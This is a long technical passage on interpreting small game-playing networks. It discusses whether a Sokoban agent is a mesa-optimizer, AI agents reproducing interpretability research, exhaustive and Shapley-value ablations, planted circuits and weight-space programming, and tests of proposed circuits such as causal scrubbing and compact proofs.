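*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* ends by claiming that this agent is a mesa-optimizer. The term comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), which defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally for outputs or plans that score high on an objective explicitly represented within it. Training is an optimizer in this sense, and a mesa-optimizer is a trained network that is also an optimizer. Its objective may differ from the one used in training. Because the definition concerns the network's internal structure, good play alone doesn't show that the agent is a mesa-optimizer.

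The evidence for internal search is fairly strong. The network extends competing routes at the same time, abandons those that hit a wall and selects one. Changing the relevant kernels or activations changes the outcome. Taufeeque and colleagues' probes had not provided this kind of evidence in 2024. The evidence also fits Bush and colleagues' less demanding definition of planning, which requires an agent to form plans, evaluate them by their predicted consequences and act on them, but doesn't require an explicit objective.

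The agent's objective is harder to find. The researchers propose that the path channels' activations work like a learned value, since targets raise them, obstacles lower them and the agent follows the path with the strongest activations. They also note that this value differs from the training reward. The reward deducts 0.1 points for each move, but the activations do not reflect the length of a path. The agent usually picks the shorter route only because that route takes fewer extensions to complete.

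They showed this by starting the network with two partly finished plans in its memory, one for a 13-square route and the other for a 7-square route. When both plans stopped two squares short of the target, the network chose the longer route, which reached the target with the stronger activation. When the longer plan stopped three squares short and the shorter plan stopped two squares short, the network chose the shorter route.

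The researchers interpret this as a learned objective of finding a valid plan as soon as possible. On a narrower reading, the two paths simply race, and no part of the network represents what makes one plan better than another. The researchers describe the preference for short paths as implicit in the way the plan develops, which is hard to reconcile with a definition that requires an explicit objective.

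One reply is that the agent's objective is to connect a box to a target. The network does represent the targets and builds its plans around them. But breadth-first search, a textbook method for finding a route, also stops at the first path that reaches its goal. If that goal counts as an explicit objective, the Sokoban agent is a mesa-optimizer, but so is any learned route-finder that works this way, which makes the claim less striking than it sounds.

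There is also little evidence about objectives for the level as a whole. To solve a level, the agent must assign four boxes to four targets and move them in a workable order, and these decisions are where it would most need to compare complete plans. The account explains them much less well than it explains how the network finds a route for a single box. For now, the evidence supports calling the agent a learned planner, but calling it a mesa-optimizer depends on a loose reading of "explicitly represented".

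### AI agents repeat the research

In October 2026, Du and Chung described in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* how they gave AI agents the question that Bush and colleagues had studied, whether trained Sokoban networks form internal plans. Chung had also worked on the earlier study. The agents received the game and a trained network, but not the original paper or internet access.

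Each run used six agents, based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They worked in Station, a software environment where agents choose their own research directions, run experiments and publish papers for one another. One agent became a supervisor and kept the others on their chosen direction for at least 60 rounds. Every 50 rounds, each agent had to review its work as an outside expert would.

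Du and Chung divided the original paper's findings into 11 items before the runs began. Over three runs, the agents recovered an average of 8.33 items, or 75.8%.

| Kind of finding | Items | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Probes for future moves | 4 | 99.1% |
| How plans form and change | 4 | 63.9% |
| Effects of changing the plan | 3 | 60.5% |

Two other research systems, one of them tested with each of the three models, recovered between 6.1% and 19.2% of the findings. Early on, they often chose unsuitable variables to probe, which spoiled their later experiments. Station's share fell to 57.9% without the supervisor and the regular reviews, and it fell especially far for findings about changing the plan.

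The Station agents did not discover that the network plans from both ends. They were good at finding what the activations predict but weaker at working out how the network builds the plan. The score for the experiments on changing the plan is harder to interpret, because two of its three items specify a method. One requires using a direction learned by a probe, and the other requires levels with a short and a long route, so an agent that demonstrated the same effect in another way would lose those points.

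GPT-5.5 graded the reports. One of the original paper's authors, who didn't know which system had written each report, agreed with it on 64 of 66 judgements. The models may have seen the original paper in training, since it appeared in April 2025 and some of them have knowledge from as late as January 2026. But simple recall seems unlikely to explain Station's result, because the other systems used the same models and found much less, and Station's agents missed the search from both ends even though it is in the paper's abstract.

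The author also rated 24 research proposals that went beyond the original findings and gave 75% of them a score of 1 or 2 out of 5. Most focused on details that would reveal little about how the network plans.

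## Networks in which every part was removed or planted

The Sokoban researchers tested their account with ablations and edits, but those methods can mislead too. One way to check them is to remove every part of a small network, alone and in combination, and compare the exact effects with the conclusions a simpler method would give. Another is to build a network around a known mechanism and see whether a method finds it.

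### A chip with every transistor removed in turn

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip virtually identical to the Atari console's processor. Another team had photographed the chip and rebuilt its 3,510 transistors in a simulator. Engineers understand this processor completely, so Jonas and Kording could compare each method's results with how the chip works.

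"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" removed one transistor at a time from a simulated chip and checked whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play the games, so the test was only whether they started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two of the games.

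Some transistors mattered for only one game, a finding that Jonas and Kording describe as "grossly misleading" because it suggests that one of them is a "Donkey Kong transistor". Each transistor belongs to a simple component, such as a circuit that adds binary digits. The games are different programs running on the same chip, and any program can use that component. Presumably only one of the three programs happened to need it while starting up, so the result is weak evidence about whether a fourth game would need it.

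The measurements were correct, since the game doesn't start without that transistor. But it is a mistake to conclude that a part is *for* a game because the game needs it. Jonas and Kording suggest that the removals would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation, such as one sum. The equivalent for a game-playing agent is to measure a single decision in chosen states rather than the final score, which depends on everything the agent does.

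Matching activity to known variables was no more reliable. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but the five shown in the paper have no direct role in setting it. The researchers suspect that activity and brightness both varied with the stage of the game.

### A Space Invaders network of 19 neurons

Removing parts one at a time can also mislead us about whether a part matters at all. Fakhar and Hilgetag found a clear case in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (2022), using a tiny network that plays Space Invaders, a game where the player shoots at descending aliens and dodges their fire.

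The researchers evolved this network instead of training it by gradient descent. Their algorithm starts with a population of simple random networks, has them all play, and recombines and mutates the best ones. It changes which connections exist as well as their weights. The researchers ran it 32 times and kept the highest-scoring network. A separate network, trained beforehand, compresses each screen into six numbers. The evolved network receives the numbers for two frames, because a single frame doesn't show which way a laser beam is moving. It has 19 neurons (12 inputs, one hidden neuron and six outputs) and 51 active connections.

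The network scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play. It scored 175 when the researchers replaced its input with noise and 129 when they shuffled its weights, so its play depends on both its input and its weights. It still plays far worse than people, who average 1,652.

The researchers then removed each neuron by cutting all its connections, and measured the score over 512 sets of 16 games. Removing input neuron −1 or −9 did the most damage, while removing neuron 0 had almost no effect. But when they cut the connections one by one, cutting neuron 0's connection to itself did the most damage.

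These results seem to contradict each other, because removing neuron 0 cuts that same connection along with ten others. They differ because neuron 0 is the output for "do nothing". Input neuron −4 raises its activation, and neuron 0's connection to itself lowers it again.

| Connections cut | What happens to "do nothing" | Play |
|---|---|---|
| none | the self-connection holds it down | normal |
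| self-connection | the input from −4 drives it up, and it often wins | much worse |
| input from −4 | nothing drives it up | normal |
| both | nothing drives it up | normal |

The second cut reverses the damage done by the first. Neuroscientists call this a paradoxical lesion effect, and first described it in cats. The self-connection is therefore essential only while the input from −4 is present, which removing connections one at a time cannot reveal.

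### Sharing the credit between parts

To take combinations into account, Fakhar and Hilgetag used the Shapley value, which game theorists devised to divide a group's earnings fairly among its members. Let v(S) be the network's performance when only the parts in the set S are working. Start with nothing working and add the parts back one at a time, in some order. The contribution of part i is the change in performance when it joins the parts already in place. Its Shapley value is the average of this contribution over all possible orders:

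φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ_R [v(S_R ∪ {i}) − v(S_R)],

where n is the number of parts, R is an order, and S_R is the set of parts that come before i in that order. Two interchangeable parts get the same value, and a part that never changes the result gets 0. The values add up to the performance of the whole network minus its performance with every part removed. Fakhar and Hilgetag give the total simply as the intact score of 337, which is right only if the network scores nothing with every part removed.

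We can see why this helps by replacing h1 in the toy Catch agent with two copies, h1a and h1b. Each copy still computes ReLU(b − p) but passes only half of it to the score for "right". With the ball in column 4 and the paddle in column 1, each copy outputs 3 and contributes 1.5. We define v as 1 if the agent chooses right and 0 otherwise.

| Copies working | Score for right | Score for stay | Action | v |
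|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0.5 | stay | 0 |
| h1a only | 1.5 | 0.5 | right | 1 |
| h1b only | 1.5 | 0.5 | right | 1 |
| both | 3 | 0.5 | right | 1 |

Removing either copy alone leaves the action unchanged, so each appears unnecessary. Neuro4ML's *Manipulating*, part of an online neuroscience course, uses two parallel units like these to warn against single removals. The Shapley value averages each copy's contribution over the two orders in which the copies can be added. The first copy added changes v from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each has a value of (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2. The unit h2 is inactive in this state and has a value of 0.

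However, a value of 1/2 doesn't show that the copies can replace each other. If the ball is moved to column 2, each copy contributes only 0.5, which ties with the score for staying. If the agent stays in a tie, it needs both copies in order to move right. Whichever copy comes second gets all the credit, so the average is again 1/2 each.

A measure of interaction distinguishes the two cases. It equals the value of the pair minus the value of each copy when the other is missing. With the ball in column 4, this gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, which indicates redundancy. With the ball in column 2, it gives 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, which means the copies achieve more together than separately.

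As with activation patching, measuring scores instead of actions can change the result. When the ball is in column 4, removing either copy lowers the score for "right" from 3 to 1.5, so the scores would have revealed both copies without any combined removals.

### What the combined removals found

The 51 connections of the Space Invaders network have 2⁵¹ (about 2.3 × 10¹⁵) combinations, too many to test. Fakhar and Hilgetag therefore estimated the Shapley values by sampling 1,000 orders for the neurons and 1,000 for the connections. These orders produced about 70,000 different combinations, and the network played 16 games with each.

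Neuron 0, which had seemed irrelevant, now ranked first. Its connection to itself had the highest value of any connection. The connection from neuron −4 to neuron 0 had a clearly negative value, although cutting it alone had changed almost nothing. These two connections also had the strongest positive interaction of any pair.

The value is negative because the input from −4 makes the agent freeze whenever the self-connection is missing, so on average the network performs better without that input. The mechanism explains less well why neuron 0 itself ranks first. Removing the neuron cuts both connections together, which does not harm an otherwise intact network, so its high value must come from combinations in which other neurons are also missing.

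Shapley values generally draw most of their evidence from badly damaged networks, because on average half of the other parts are missing when the method measures a part's contribution. Networks missing only a few parts seem more relevant to the question of which parts the intact agent uses. A full table of the effects of removing each part and each pair of parts might answer that question better than one Shapley value per part.

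The researchers also measured how much each single removal disturbed the correlations between the neurons' activities. The removals that disturbed them most also lowered the score most, but the disturbance had no relation to the Shapley values. The agreement with the score did not independently confirm the ranking from single removals, because both measures came from removing one part at a time and could miss effects that appear only when several parts are removed together.

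Fakhar and Hilgetag point out that a Shapley value measures how much a part contributes, but not what it computes. They found the mechanism only afterwards, by recording the activity of the neurons they had identified from these values. They recommend using single removals to test a specific hypothesis, not to map which parts matter.

### Checking a fast method against every removal

Removing each part in turn takes at least one run per part, which requires a lot of compute in a large network. Researchers therefore often use gradients to estimate the effects for all connections at once. In a network small enough to remove every part in turn, they can check how accurate these estimates are.

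In *FlyHack* (October 2026), Dhawan studied a model of the fly's visual system rather than a game agent. The model's wiring follows a map of the connections between 64 types of cell in the fly's brain, and its developers trained the remaining 734 parameters to estimate motion in films. All the connections from one cell type to another share one strength, which gives 604 classes of connection. Dhawan removed each class in turn from ten trained copies of the model and measured how their motion estimates changed.

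The fast method, edge attribution patching, assumes the output changes linearly. It multiplies the gradient by the difference between the signal a connection carries and the signal that replaces it, so the result depends on the replacement. In the toy agent with b = 4 and p = 1, h1 receives +4 from the ball and −1 from the paddle. The average signals over all 25 states are +2 from the ball and −2 from the paddle. The gradient is 1 for both connections.

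| Connection into h1 | Replacement | Estimated fall in the score for right | Exact fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| from the ball | zero | 4 | 3 |
| from the ball | average | 2 | 2 |
| from the paddle | zero | −1 | −1 |
| from the paddle | average | 1 | 1 |

The first estimate is wrong because the rectifier stops h1 from going below 0. Both estimates in the paddle rows are correct, but replacing the paddle's signal with zero raises the score for "right", while replacing it with the average lowers the score. Anyone who used the effect of the zero replacement to predict the effect of the average replacement would get even the direction wrong.

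The same thing happened in the fly model. Dhawan replaced each connection's signal with its average over other films and ranked the connections by the exact effect. The rank correlation with the fast method was 0.872 when that method also used the average, but only 0.126 when it used zero. (A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.) The mismatch mattered less for finding the most important connections. Of the 20 connections with the largest exact effects, about 13 were in the fast method's top 20 when it used the average, and about 10 when it used zero.

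Even ranking the connections by their exact individual effects did not produce a compact circuit. Dhawan kept only the top-ranked connections, set the rest to zero, and tested whether the model's output still matched the correct motion in at least six of eight film clips. Passing this test required a median of 320 of the 604 connections. The effects of single removals do not show which connections work as a group.

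Another experiment found circuits that were far too small. Dhawan replaced the signals of the removed connections with their averages over the *same* clip. A search then found circuits in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of only 4.5 connections, but just three of the 16 contained any path from the light receptors to the output. The averages carried information about the clip's direction of motion, so the removed connections still supplied that information to the network. An experimenter studying a game agent could make the same mistake by averaging only over frames in which the ball is on the right.

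The results also varied between copies of the model. Dhawan silenced T4 and T5, the cell types known for detecting motion in real flies, in all 50 trained copies. Afterwards, 40 copies got at most two of the eight clips right, but two copies still got six right. Some of the damage may be direct, because silencing these cells also removes 8 of the 34 inputs to the part that reads out the motion. A search for small groups of cell types that kept T4 and T5 responding to the right directions succeeded in 25 of the 50 copies. The cell type Mi1 appeared in all 25 successful groups, but the other members varied. A circuit found in one trained copy is therefore weak evidence about the others, even when they share the same wiring and task.

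### Planting a known circuit

Exhaustive removal shows the exact effect of removing each part, but not which explanation of those effects is correct. Researchers can know the explanation in advance only if they planted the mechanism themselves, as with the toy agent.

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns short programs into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to a transformer's layers. One program computes, at each position in a text, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". In the compiled network, one layer marks every "x" with a 1, and an attention head in the next layer averages the marks. The other two layers do nothing, so a method for finding circuits should return only the marking layer and the averaging head.

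Programs are fairly easy to recover from compiled networks, because each variable in the program has its own place in the activations and most of the weights are zero. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (Thurnherr and Riesen, 2024) trained a network to recover programs from the weights. The network reproduced more than 30% of the programs exactly, and more than 70% of the programs it produced computed the same function as the original.

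Lindner and colleagues tried to make their networks more realistic by training them to fit the same computation into fewer dimensions. For a program that sorts numbers, the compressed network was almost perfectly accurate, but its layers no longer produced the same outputs as the original's. The original had a separate slot for each position that a number could move to, while the compressed network seemed to store the position as a single quantity. Training had changed the mechanism, so the program no longer described exactly how the network worked.

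Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, address this by training ordinary-looking networks to keep a chosen mechanism. They assign each step of the program to a part of the network and train towards three goals:

- The network must give the right answers.
- Copying a part's activation from one run into another must change the output exactly as copying the corresponding variable would in the program.
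- Copying the activation of any part *outside* the circuit must leave the output unchanged.

An earlier version of the method lacked the third goal, and parts outside the planned circuit sometimes affected the output. With all three goals, the main networks passed every copying test on the validation data. The collection has 86 networks, and their weights resemble those of normally trained networks much more than the weights of Tracr's networks do. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses the collection, together with a set of 121 RASP programs.

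The guarantee covers copying activations between runs, but not every kind of ablation. Gupta and colleagues note that a part outside the circuit can still add a constant to the output. Copying the part's activation from another run preserves that constant, but setting the activation to zero removes the constant and may damage the network. A method that uses zero ablation could then identify the part as important, which would count as an error against the answer key even though the effect is real.

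Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the networks to compare five methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which prunes connections step by step, did clearly better than a method that learns which units to keep. Edge attribution patching did poorly in its basic form but was competitive with ACDC when it used integrated gradients, which the CoinRun researchers also used.

### Policies written by language models

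The networks from Tracr and InterpBench process sequences of symbols, and most of their programs are short exercises. In late 2026, people began using language models to plant mechanisms for games. According to *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), researchers at MIT introduced the term "weight-space programming" on 2 November 2026 to describe a language model reading or writing a network's weights directly, without training.

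Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, explains how rules can become weights. If a game variable f is a whole number, two units are enough to test whether it has reached a value c:

ReLU(f − c + 1) − ReLU(f − c) = 1 if f ≥ c, and 0 otherwise.

For c = 3, a ball in column 2 gives 0 − 0 = 0, and a ball in column 4 gives 2 − 1 = 1. A unit in the next layer can combine two such tests, g₁ and g₂, by computing ReLU(g₁ + g₂ − 1), which is 1 only if both are 1. A large weight from that unit to an action score then implements a rule such as "if the ball is in column 3 or beyond and the paddle is in column 1 or beyond, move right".

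Gross had two language models write policies for crossing a slippery frozen lake, driving a taxi and trading shares. A model checker called Storm then followed each policy through every state it could reach and computed its probability of success. This is possible because the largest environment has fewer than 17,000 states. All 18 policies achieved the best possible probability without corrections.

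The checker also found failures that other measures missed. Six of the policies were for a taxi with two jobs. When Gross added a third job, four policies completed it with certainty and the other two never did. Gross also set a safety rule that the taxi must never carry a passenger with fewer than 4 units of fuel. One policy followed the rule with certainty, although it chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of the states. A round of corrections raised this figure to 98.4%, but the policy then broke the rule every time. A further round that used the checker's feedback fixed this failure. The share of states in which a policy acts well can therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour, because many of the states counted never arise.

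A model checker verifies what a policy does, but not how its network does it. The language model also writes notes on what each neuron is for, so every policy comes with a proposed circuit. Gross suggests disabling a neuron and running the checker again to see which requirements depend on it. This test would cover every reachable state rather than a sample, but because it disables only one neuron, a second neuron with the same function could hide the effect.

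The notes are not guaranteed to be correct either. Each language model also listed some states and the action its network was meant to take in each. One network that Gross accepted took the intended action in only 7 of 15 such states. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) guards against this by comparing each written network with a separate program that gives the correct answers.

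The best example so far of a planted circuit in an Atari-style game is the Breakout network in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. It uses only 6 of the 32 units in its first layer. Two track which way the ball is moving, and the other four predict the column where it will land after bouncing off the walls. The second layer then moves the paddle towards that column. The network ignores the bricks. The language models that translated the network back into Python found the design the network's writer had described.

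### Do results on built networks carry over?

A method's failure on a built network is stronger evidence than its success. A method that can't find six working units in a first layer where the other 26 do nothing is unlikely to do better in a layer where all 32 are active. Lindner and colleagues treat tests on compiled networks as only a minimum bar.

Written networks differ from trained ones in the values of their nonzero weights as well as in their number of zeros. Lehmann (2026), in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, had language models write networks for 20 unpublished games. When the models could design the whole network, 93% of the parameters were exactly zero, and 90% of the rest were small integers or powers of two. Lehmann calls these networks "programs in network form". When he trained the best model's designs from ordinary random weights, they solved only 1% of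 the test episodes, so training did not find anything like the written solutions within his budget.

In a second set of networks, whose design Lehmann had fixed in advance, adding random noise as large as the first step of reinforcement learning removed most of their success. Training would therefore quickly break such a mechanism rather than refine it. Methods that rely on small changes, such as gradients, may behave quite differently on networks this brittle.

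Building a network also works better for some tasks than others. A short program can play Breakout by predicting where the ball will land and moving there. Recognising handwritten digits has no such short program, and the networks that a language model wrote for it averaged 50% accuracy, compared with 97% for a trained network of the same size. A collection of written networks will therefore mostly cover tasks that people already know how to describe in a few rules. Lindsay warns that methods developed on such tidy examples may find only the simple mechanisms that researchers already expect.

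The networks in InterpBench are more like normally trained ones than Tracr's are. After the same pruning procedure, their accuracy correlated more closely with that of trained networks. But their training makes backups unlikely. If a second part could do the same job, copying a new activation into the first would not have its full effect, and training penalises this. Real agents do have backups. The CoinRun agent could still detect many buzzsaws without its main detector, and the Sokoban agent has several channels for each direction. A method could therefore do well on InterpBench and still miss the redundancy that makes single removals misleading.

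Methods rank differently when tested on planted circuits than when tested against exhaustive removal. On InterpBench, basic edge attribution patching did poorly and integrated gradients improved it. In the fly model, the basic method had a rank correlation of 0.872 with the exact effects, while integrated gradients averaged about 0.48, even with the matching replacement. The two studies don't contradict each other outright, because Gupta and colleagues scored whether a part belonged to the circuit, whereas Dhawan scored the size of its effect, and they applied integrated gradients in different ways to very different networks. Still, neither ranking can be relied on for a game-playing agent.

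Checking the method on the agent itself seems better, and often takes little compute because game agents are small. The Sokoban network has 96 channels, so a complete table of single and paired removals would need only 96 + 4,560 ablations for each state and each kind of replacement. The table would show where a faster method's estimates are wrong and which channels can stand in for each other, though it would not explain the network.

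## Testing a proposed circuit

Ablations show how a network behaves when parts of it are removed. An explanation of a circuit also describes what the parts do together, so it makes predictions that can turn out to be wrong. Researchers have devised several ways to test such predictions, mostly for language models. Each test rejects some wrong explanations but misses others, and an agent that plays whole games needs extra checks.

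### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) sets out three criteria for a circuit and describes one in GPT-2 that chooses between two names. For example, given a text in which John and Mary go to a shop and John gives someone a drink, the model has to supply "Mary". Let M be the whole network, C the circuit, and F(C) the average performance when everything outside C is ablated.

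- The circuit is faithful if F(C) is close to F(M).
- It is complete if the circuit and the whole network also respond alike to damage. For every set K of parts of C, |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small.
- It is minimal if every part matters at some point. For each part v, there should be a set K of other parts of C such that, once K is gone, removing v as well changes performance a great deal.

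The toy Catch agent with two copies of h1 shows that a faithful circuit can be incomplete. With the ball in column 4 and the paddle in column 1, either copy alone makes the agent move right, so a circuit containing only h1a is perfectly faithful. But if K is h1a, removing K leaves the circuit empty, while the whole network still moves right through h1b. The circuit with both copies is complete, and it is also minimal because each copy determines the move once the other is removed. Adding h2 would make the circuit non-minimal, since h2 makes no difference in this state whatever else is removed.

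The GPT-2 circuit reached 87% of the whole model's performance, measured by the gap between the model's scores for the two names. There are too many sets K to test them all, so the researchers first tried random sets and groups of attention heads with the same role. The circuit looked complete in these tests. The researchers then built sets one part at a time to maximize the mismatch, and found mismatches of up to 87% of the model's normal performance, which showed that the circuit was incomplete.

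A simpler circuit that left out the backup heads came even closer to the whole model's score of 3.56, missing it by 0.10 while the fuller circuit missed it by 0.46. Comparing the two by faithfulness alone would therefore have favored the simpler circuit, even though it was worse. Removing components at random was enough to show that it was incomplete.

A proposed circuit can also fail to match the full model by outperforming it. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a set of 189 attention heads that scored 0.89 on one version of a task, while the intact model scored 0.55. The parts left out of the circuit probably include some that normally work against the correct answer.

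*Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) tests completeness with less computation by removing the circuit and checking whether the rest of the network can still do the task. This is the single case K = C. The test would expose h1b in the toy agent, but it could miss a backup that works only while part of the circuit is intact.

### Comparing the network with a program

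A circuit can meet all three criteria without anyone knowing what it computes. Geiger and colleagues propose causal abstraction as a way to test that knowledge and to avoid "just-so" stories about networks. A simple program is a good account of a network if changing a variable in the program has the same effect as changing the matching activations in the network. The usual experiment is an interchange test:

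1. Write a program for the behaviour, with named variables.
2. State which activations carry each variable.
3. Choose a base state and a donor state. In the program, give the variable its donor value and compute the action for the base state.
4. In the network, copy the matching activations from the donor run into the base run, and compare the action with the program's.

Suppose two researchers disagree about what h1 and h2 carry in the toy agent. One thinks they carry the ball's column minus the paddle's, while the other thinks they carry the ball's column, which the agent then compares with the paddle's. In the base state, the ball is in column 4 and the paddle is in column 3. In the donor state, the ball is in column 2 and the paddle is in column 0.

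Under the first program, the donor's value is 2 − 0 = 2, which is positive, so the prediction is "right". Under the second, the donor's value is column 2 and the base state's paddle is in column 3, so the prediction is "left". Copying both units gives h1 = 2 and h2 = 0, and the network chooses right, so the second program is wrong.

However, this pair doesn't establish that the network implements the first program. The agent moves right in both states, so someone who claimed that h1 and h2 do nothing would also have predicted "right". Researchers test many pairs and report the interchange accuracy, the share of pairs in which the network and the program choose the same action. The toy agent has 25 × 25 = 625 pairs.

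| Claim about h1 and h2 | Accuracy, all 625 pairs | Accuracy, first frames only |
|---|---|---|
| They carry ball minus paddle | 100% | 100% |
| They carry only the direction to move | 100% | 100% |
| They carry the ball's column | 52% | 100% |
| They don't affect the action | 36% | 36% |

The column program's 52% accuracy should be compared with the 36% achieved by assuming that the units do nothing. The last column of the table uses only first frames, in which the paddle is always in column 2. The column program scores perfectly on these pairs because both states have the same paddle position, so the choice of pairs matters more than their number.

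The first two claims both get 100% interchange accuracy everywhere. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) points out that this measure uses only the program's answer, so programs that always give the same answers get the same accuracy. Measuring the score for "right" instead of the action distinguishes the two claims. The swap above raises that score from 1 to 2, which a program that stores only the direction can't predict.

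Researchers also have to think of the right program to test. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* notes that those who test the wrong hypotheses may miss structure that is there.

### Causal scrubbing

An interchange test usually swaps one or a few variables. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) instead makes every replacement that a hypothesis permits at once. If an activation carries a certain variable under the hypothesis, the experimenter replaces the activation with its value from another randomly chosen state where that variable is the same. If the activation doesn't matter under the hypothesis, the replacement can come from any state. The procedure works backwards from the output, repeating these replacements for the inputs of each part. If the hypothesis is right, performance should hardly change.

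To test the claim that h1 and h2 carry ball minus paddle, the experimenter can replace their activations in a base state where the difference is 1 with those from any other state where it is 1. The action never changes. To test the claim that they carry the ball's column, the experimenter can take the replacement activations from any state with the ball in the same column. The agent then keeps its usual action only 52% of the time on average.

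Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance. For this test, 0% of performance is the loss with shuffled labels and 100% is the normal loss. A hypothesis about three attention heads recovered 88% when it described where two of the heads get their information, 84% when it described this only for the third head, and 72% when it described this for all three. For a language model that continues repeated sequences, the standard account of the mechanism recovered only 35%, and several additions to the account raised this to 86%.

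The method therefore catches explanations that are too simple, but it can't distinguish between two variables that always vary together in the data. It can also overrate an explanation that leaves something out. Suppose a network has a rule of thumb and a second part that suppresses the rule when it doesn't apply. On inputs where the rule works, scrubbing the second part improves performance, which can hide damage elsewhere.

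Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, later wrote in the comments that the work's main contribution was its negative results. He doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a network larger than a toy, and recommended judging interpretability methods by practical tasks instead. Another commenter replied that the method had worked fairly well on many tiny models.

### Checking every step

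Interchange tests and scrubbing both judge an explanation by the network's final output. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, also check the steps on the way. They require two translations for each step, one from activations to the program's variable and one from the variable back to activations. An explanation is then valid, up to an error rate ε, if it satisfies four axioms:

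- Running the program up to any step gives the same variable as running the network to that point and translating.
- Each step of the program also gives the right variable when it starts from the variable translated from the network.
- Replacing the first part of the network, up to any step, with the program leaves the final output unchanged.
- Replacing any single step of the network with the program's step leaves the final output unchanged.

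The researchers estimate ε by counting how often each condition fails on test inputs. They check the steps individually and in sequence because errors can build up. If each of ten steps is wrong 5% of the time, the whole sequence could be wrong up to half the time.

For the toy agent, the column program fails the first axiom, so it can be rejected without any swap. The two units have nine possible pairs of values, one for each difference from −4 to 4. A translation can assign only one column to each pair, so it can give the ball's correct column in at most 9 of the 25 states. The "difference" and "direction" programs both satisfy all four axioms exactly.

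Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to two networks, one that adds numbers modulo a fixed number and one that decides whether small logical formulas can be true. They describe the axioms as necessary but perhaps not always sufficient.

### Proving how well the network performs

All of these tests can miss a rare failure if they rely on a sample of inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turn the explanation into a proof that the network's accuracy over all inputs is at least some number. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, they have to use the worst case in the proof. They compare this to an ablation that gives the unexplained parts their most damaging values.

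A short proof shows how the toy agent acts in every state. If b > p, then h1 is at least 1 and h2 is 0, so the score for "right" is higher than the 0.5 for staying. If b < p, the same argument gives "left", and if b = p, both units are 0 and the agent stays. These three cases make it unnecessary to check all 25 states individually, and they would also cover the million states of a grid with 1,000 columns.

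Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The table shows average results for three kinds of proof.

| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every possible input | about 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Treat the network's three main paths separately | about 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Use more of the explanation within the paths | about 2²¹ | 70.2% |

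The first proof gives the tightest bound but requires no understanding, so a tight bound is evidence for an explanation only if the proof is also short. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats the method as a test of both accuracy and simplicity. The shorter proofs lose accuracy because the explanation leaves small irregularities in the weights unexplained, and a proof must assume they all combine in the worst way. More accuracy is lost as more parts are involved, which is a serious obstacle for a deep game-playing network.

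The main demonstrations of scrubbing, the axioms and compact proofs use small transformers, though work on game agents has used parts of these methods. Mini and colleagues made the kind of replacement that scrubbing prescribes when they copied the maze agent's cheese channels from another maze with the cheese in the same place. The model checker proved how well written policies perform by following them through every reachable state, but it did not use the language models' notes about the neurons. The Sokoban researchers checked many separate predictions of their account, but they did not replace the network's steps with those of a complete program.

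### When the circuit has to play

A game agent's moves determine what it sees next, so a circuit that makes one different move may face states that the full agent never reaches. Tests of language-model circuits usually avoid this problem because the circuit only has to match one answer.

Suppose a circuit for the toy agent is right in every state except one. When the ball is in column 4 and the paddle is in column 3, it stays instead of moving right. The ball takes nine steps to fall. If the ball is equally likely to start in any of the five columns, the whole agent makes 1 in 45 of its decisions in that state. The circuit therefore matches 97.8% of the decisions in recordings of the whole agent. But when the circuit plays the game itself, the paddle gets stuck in column 3, and the circuit loses every game with the ball in column 4, or 20% of all games.

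A circuit can also get a perfect score even though its actions often differ from the agent's. For example, a circuit that stays still for the first five steps and then plays normally catches every ball, because the paddle never has to move more than two columns.

It's best to report three measurements: the circuit's agreement with the whole agent on states recorded from the whole agent, the circuit's score when it plays, and its agreement with the whole agent on the states the circuit reaches itself. The experimenter can measure the third by showing those states to the whole network. In the example above, the circuit spends eight of its nine decisions in each lost game stuck beside the ball, so the third measurement makes the fault easy to see. For a recurrent agent, the experimenter also has to feed the whole network the circuit's sequence of observations so that the network's memory is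 up to date.

The value estimate should be tested separately from the move. Suppose the toy agent also estimated its chance of a catch from h1 + h2 and the number of rows the ball still had to fall. A unit that tracked the ball's row would belong to the circuit for the value estimate but not to the circuit for the move. Removing it would make the estimate wrong without changing any action. A claim about "the agent's circuit" should therefore specify which output the circuit explains. Adding the errors in both outputs into one score would hide which output the removal affected, and the score would depend on the scale of the rewards.

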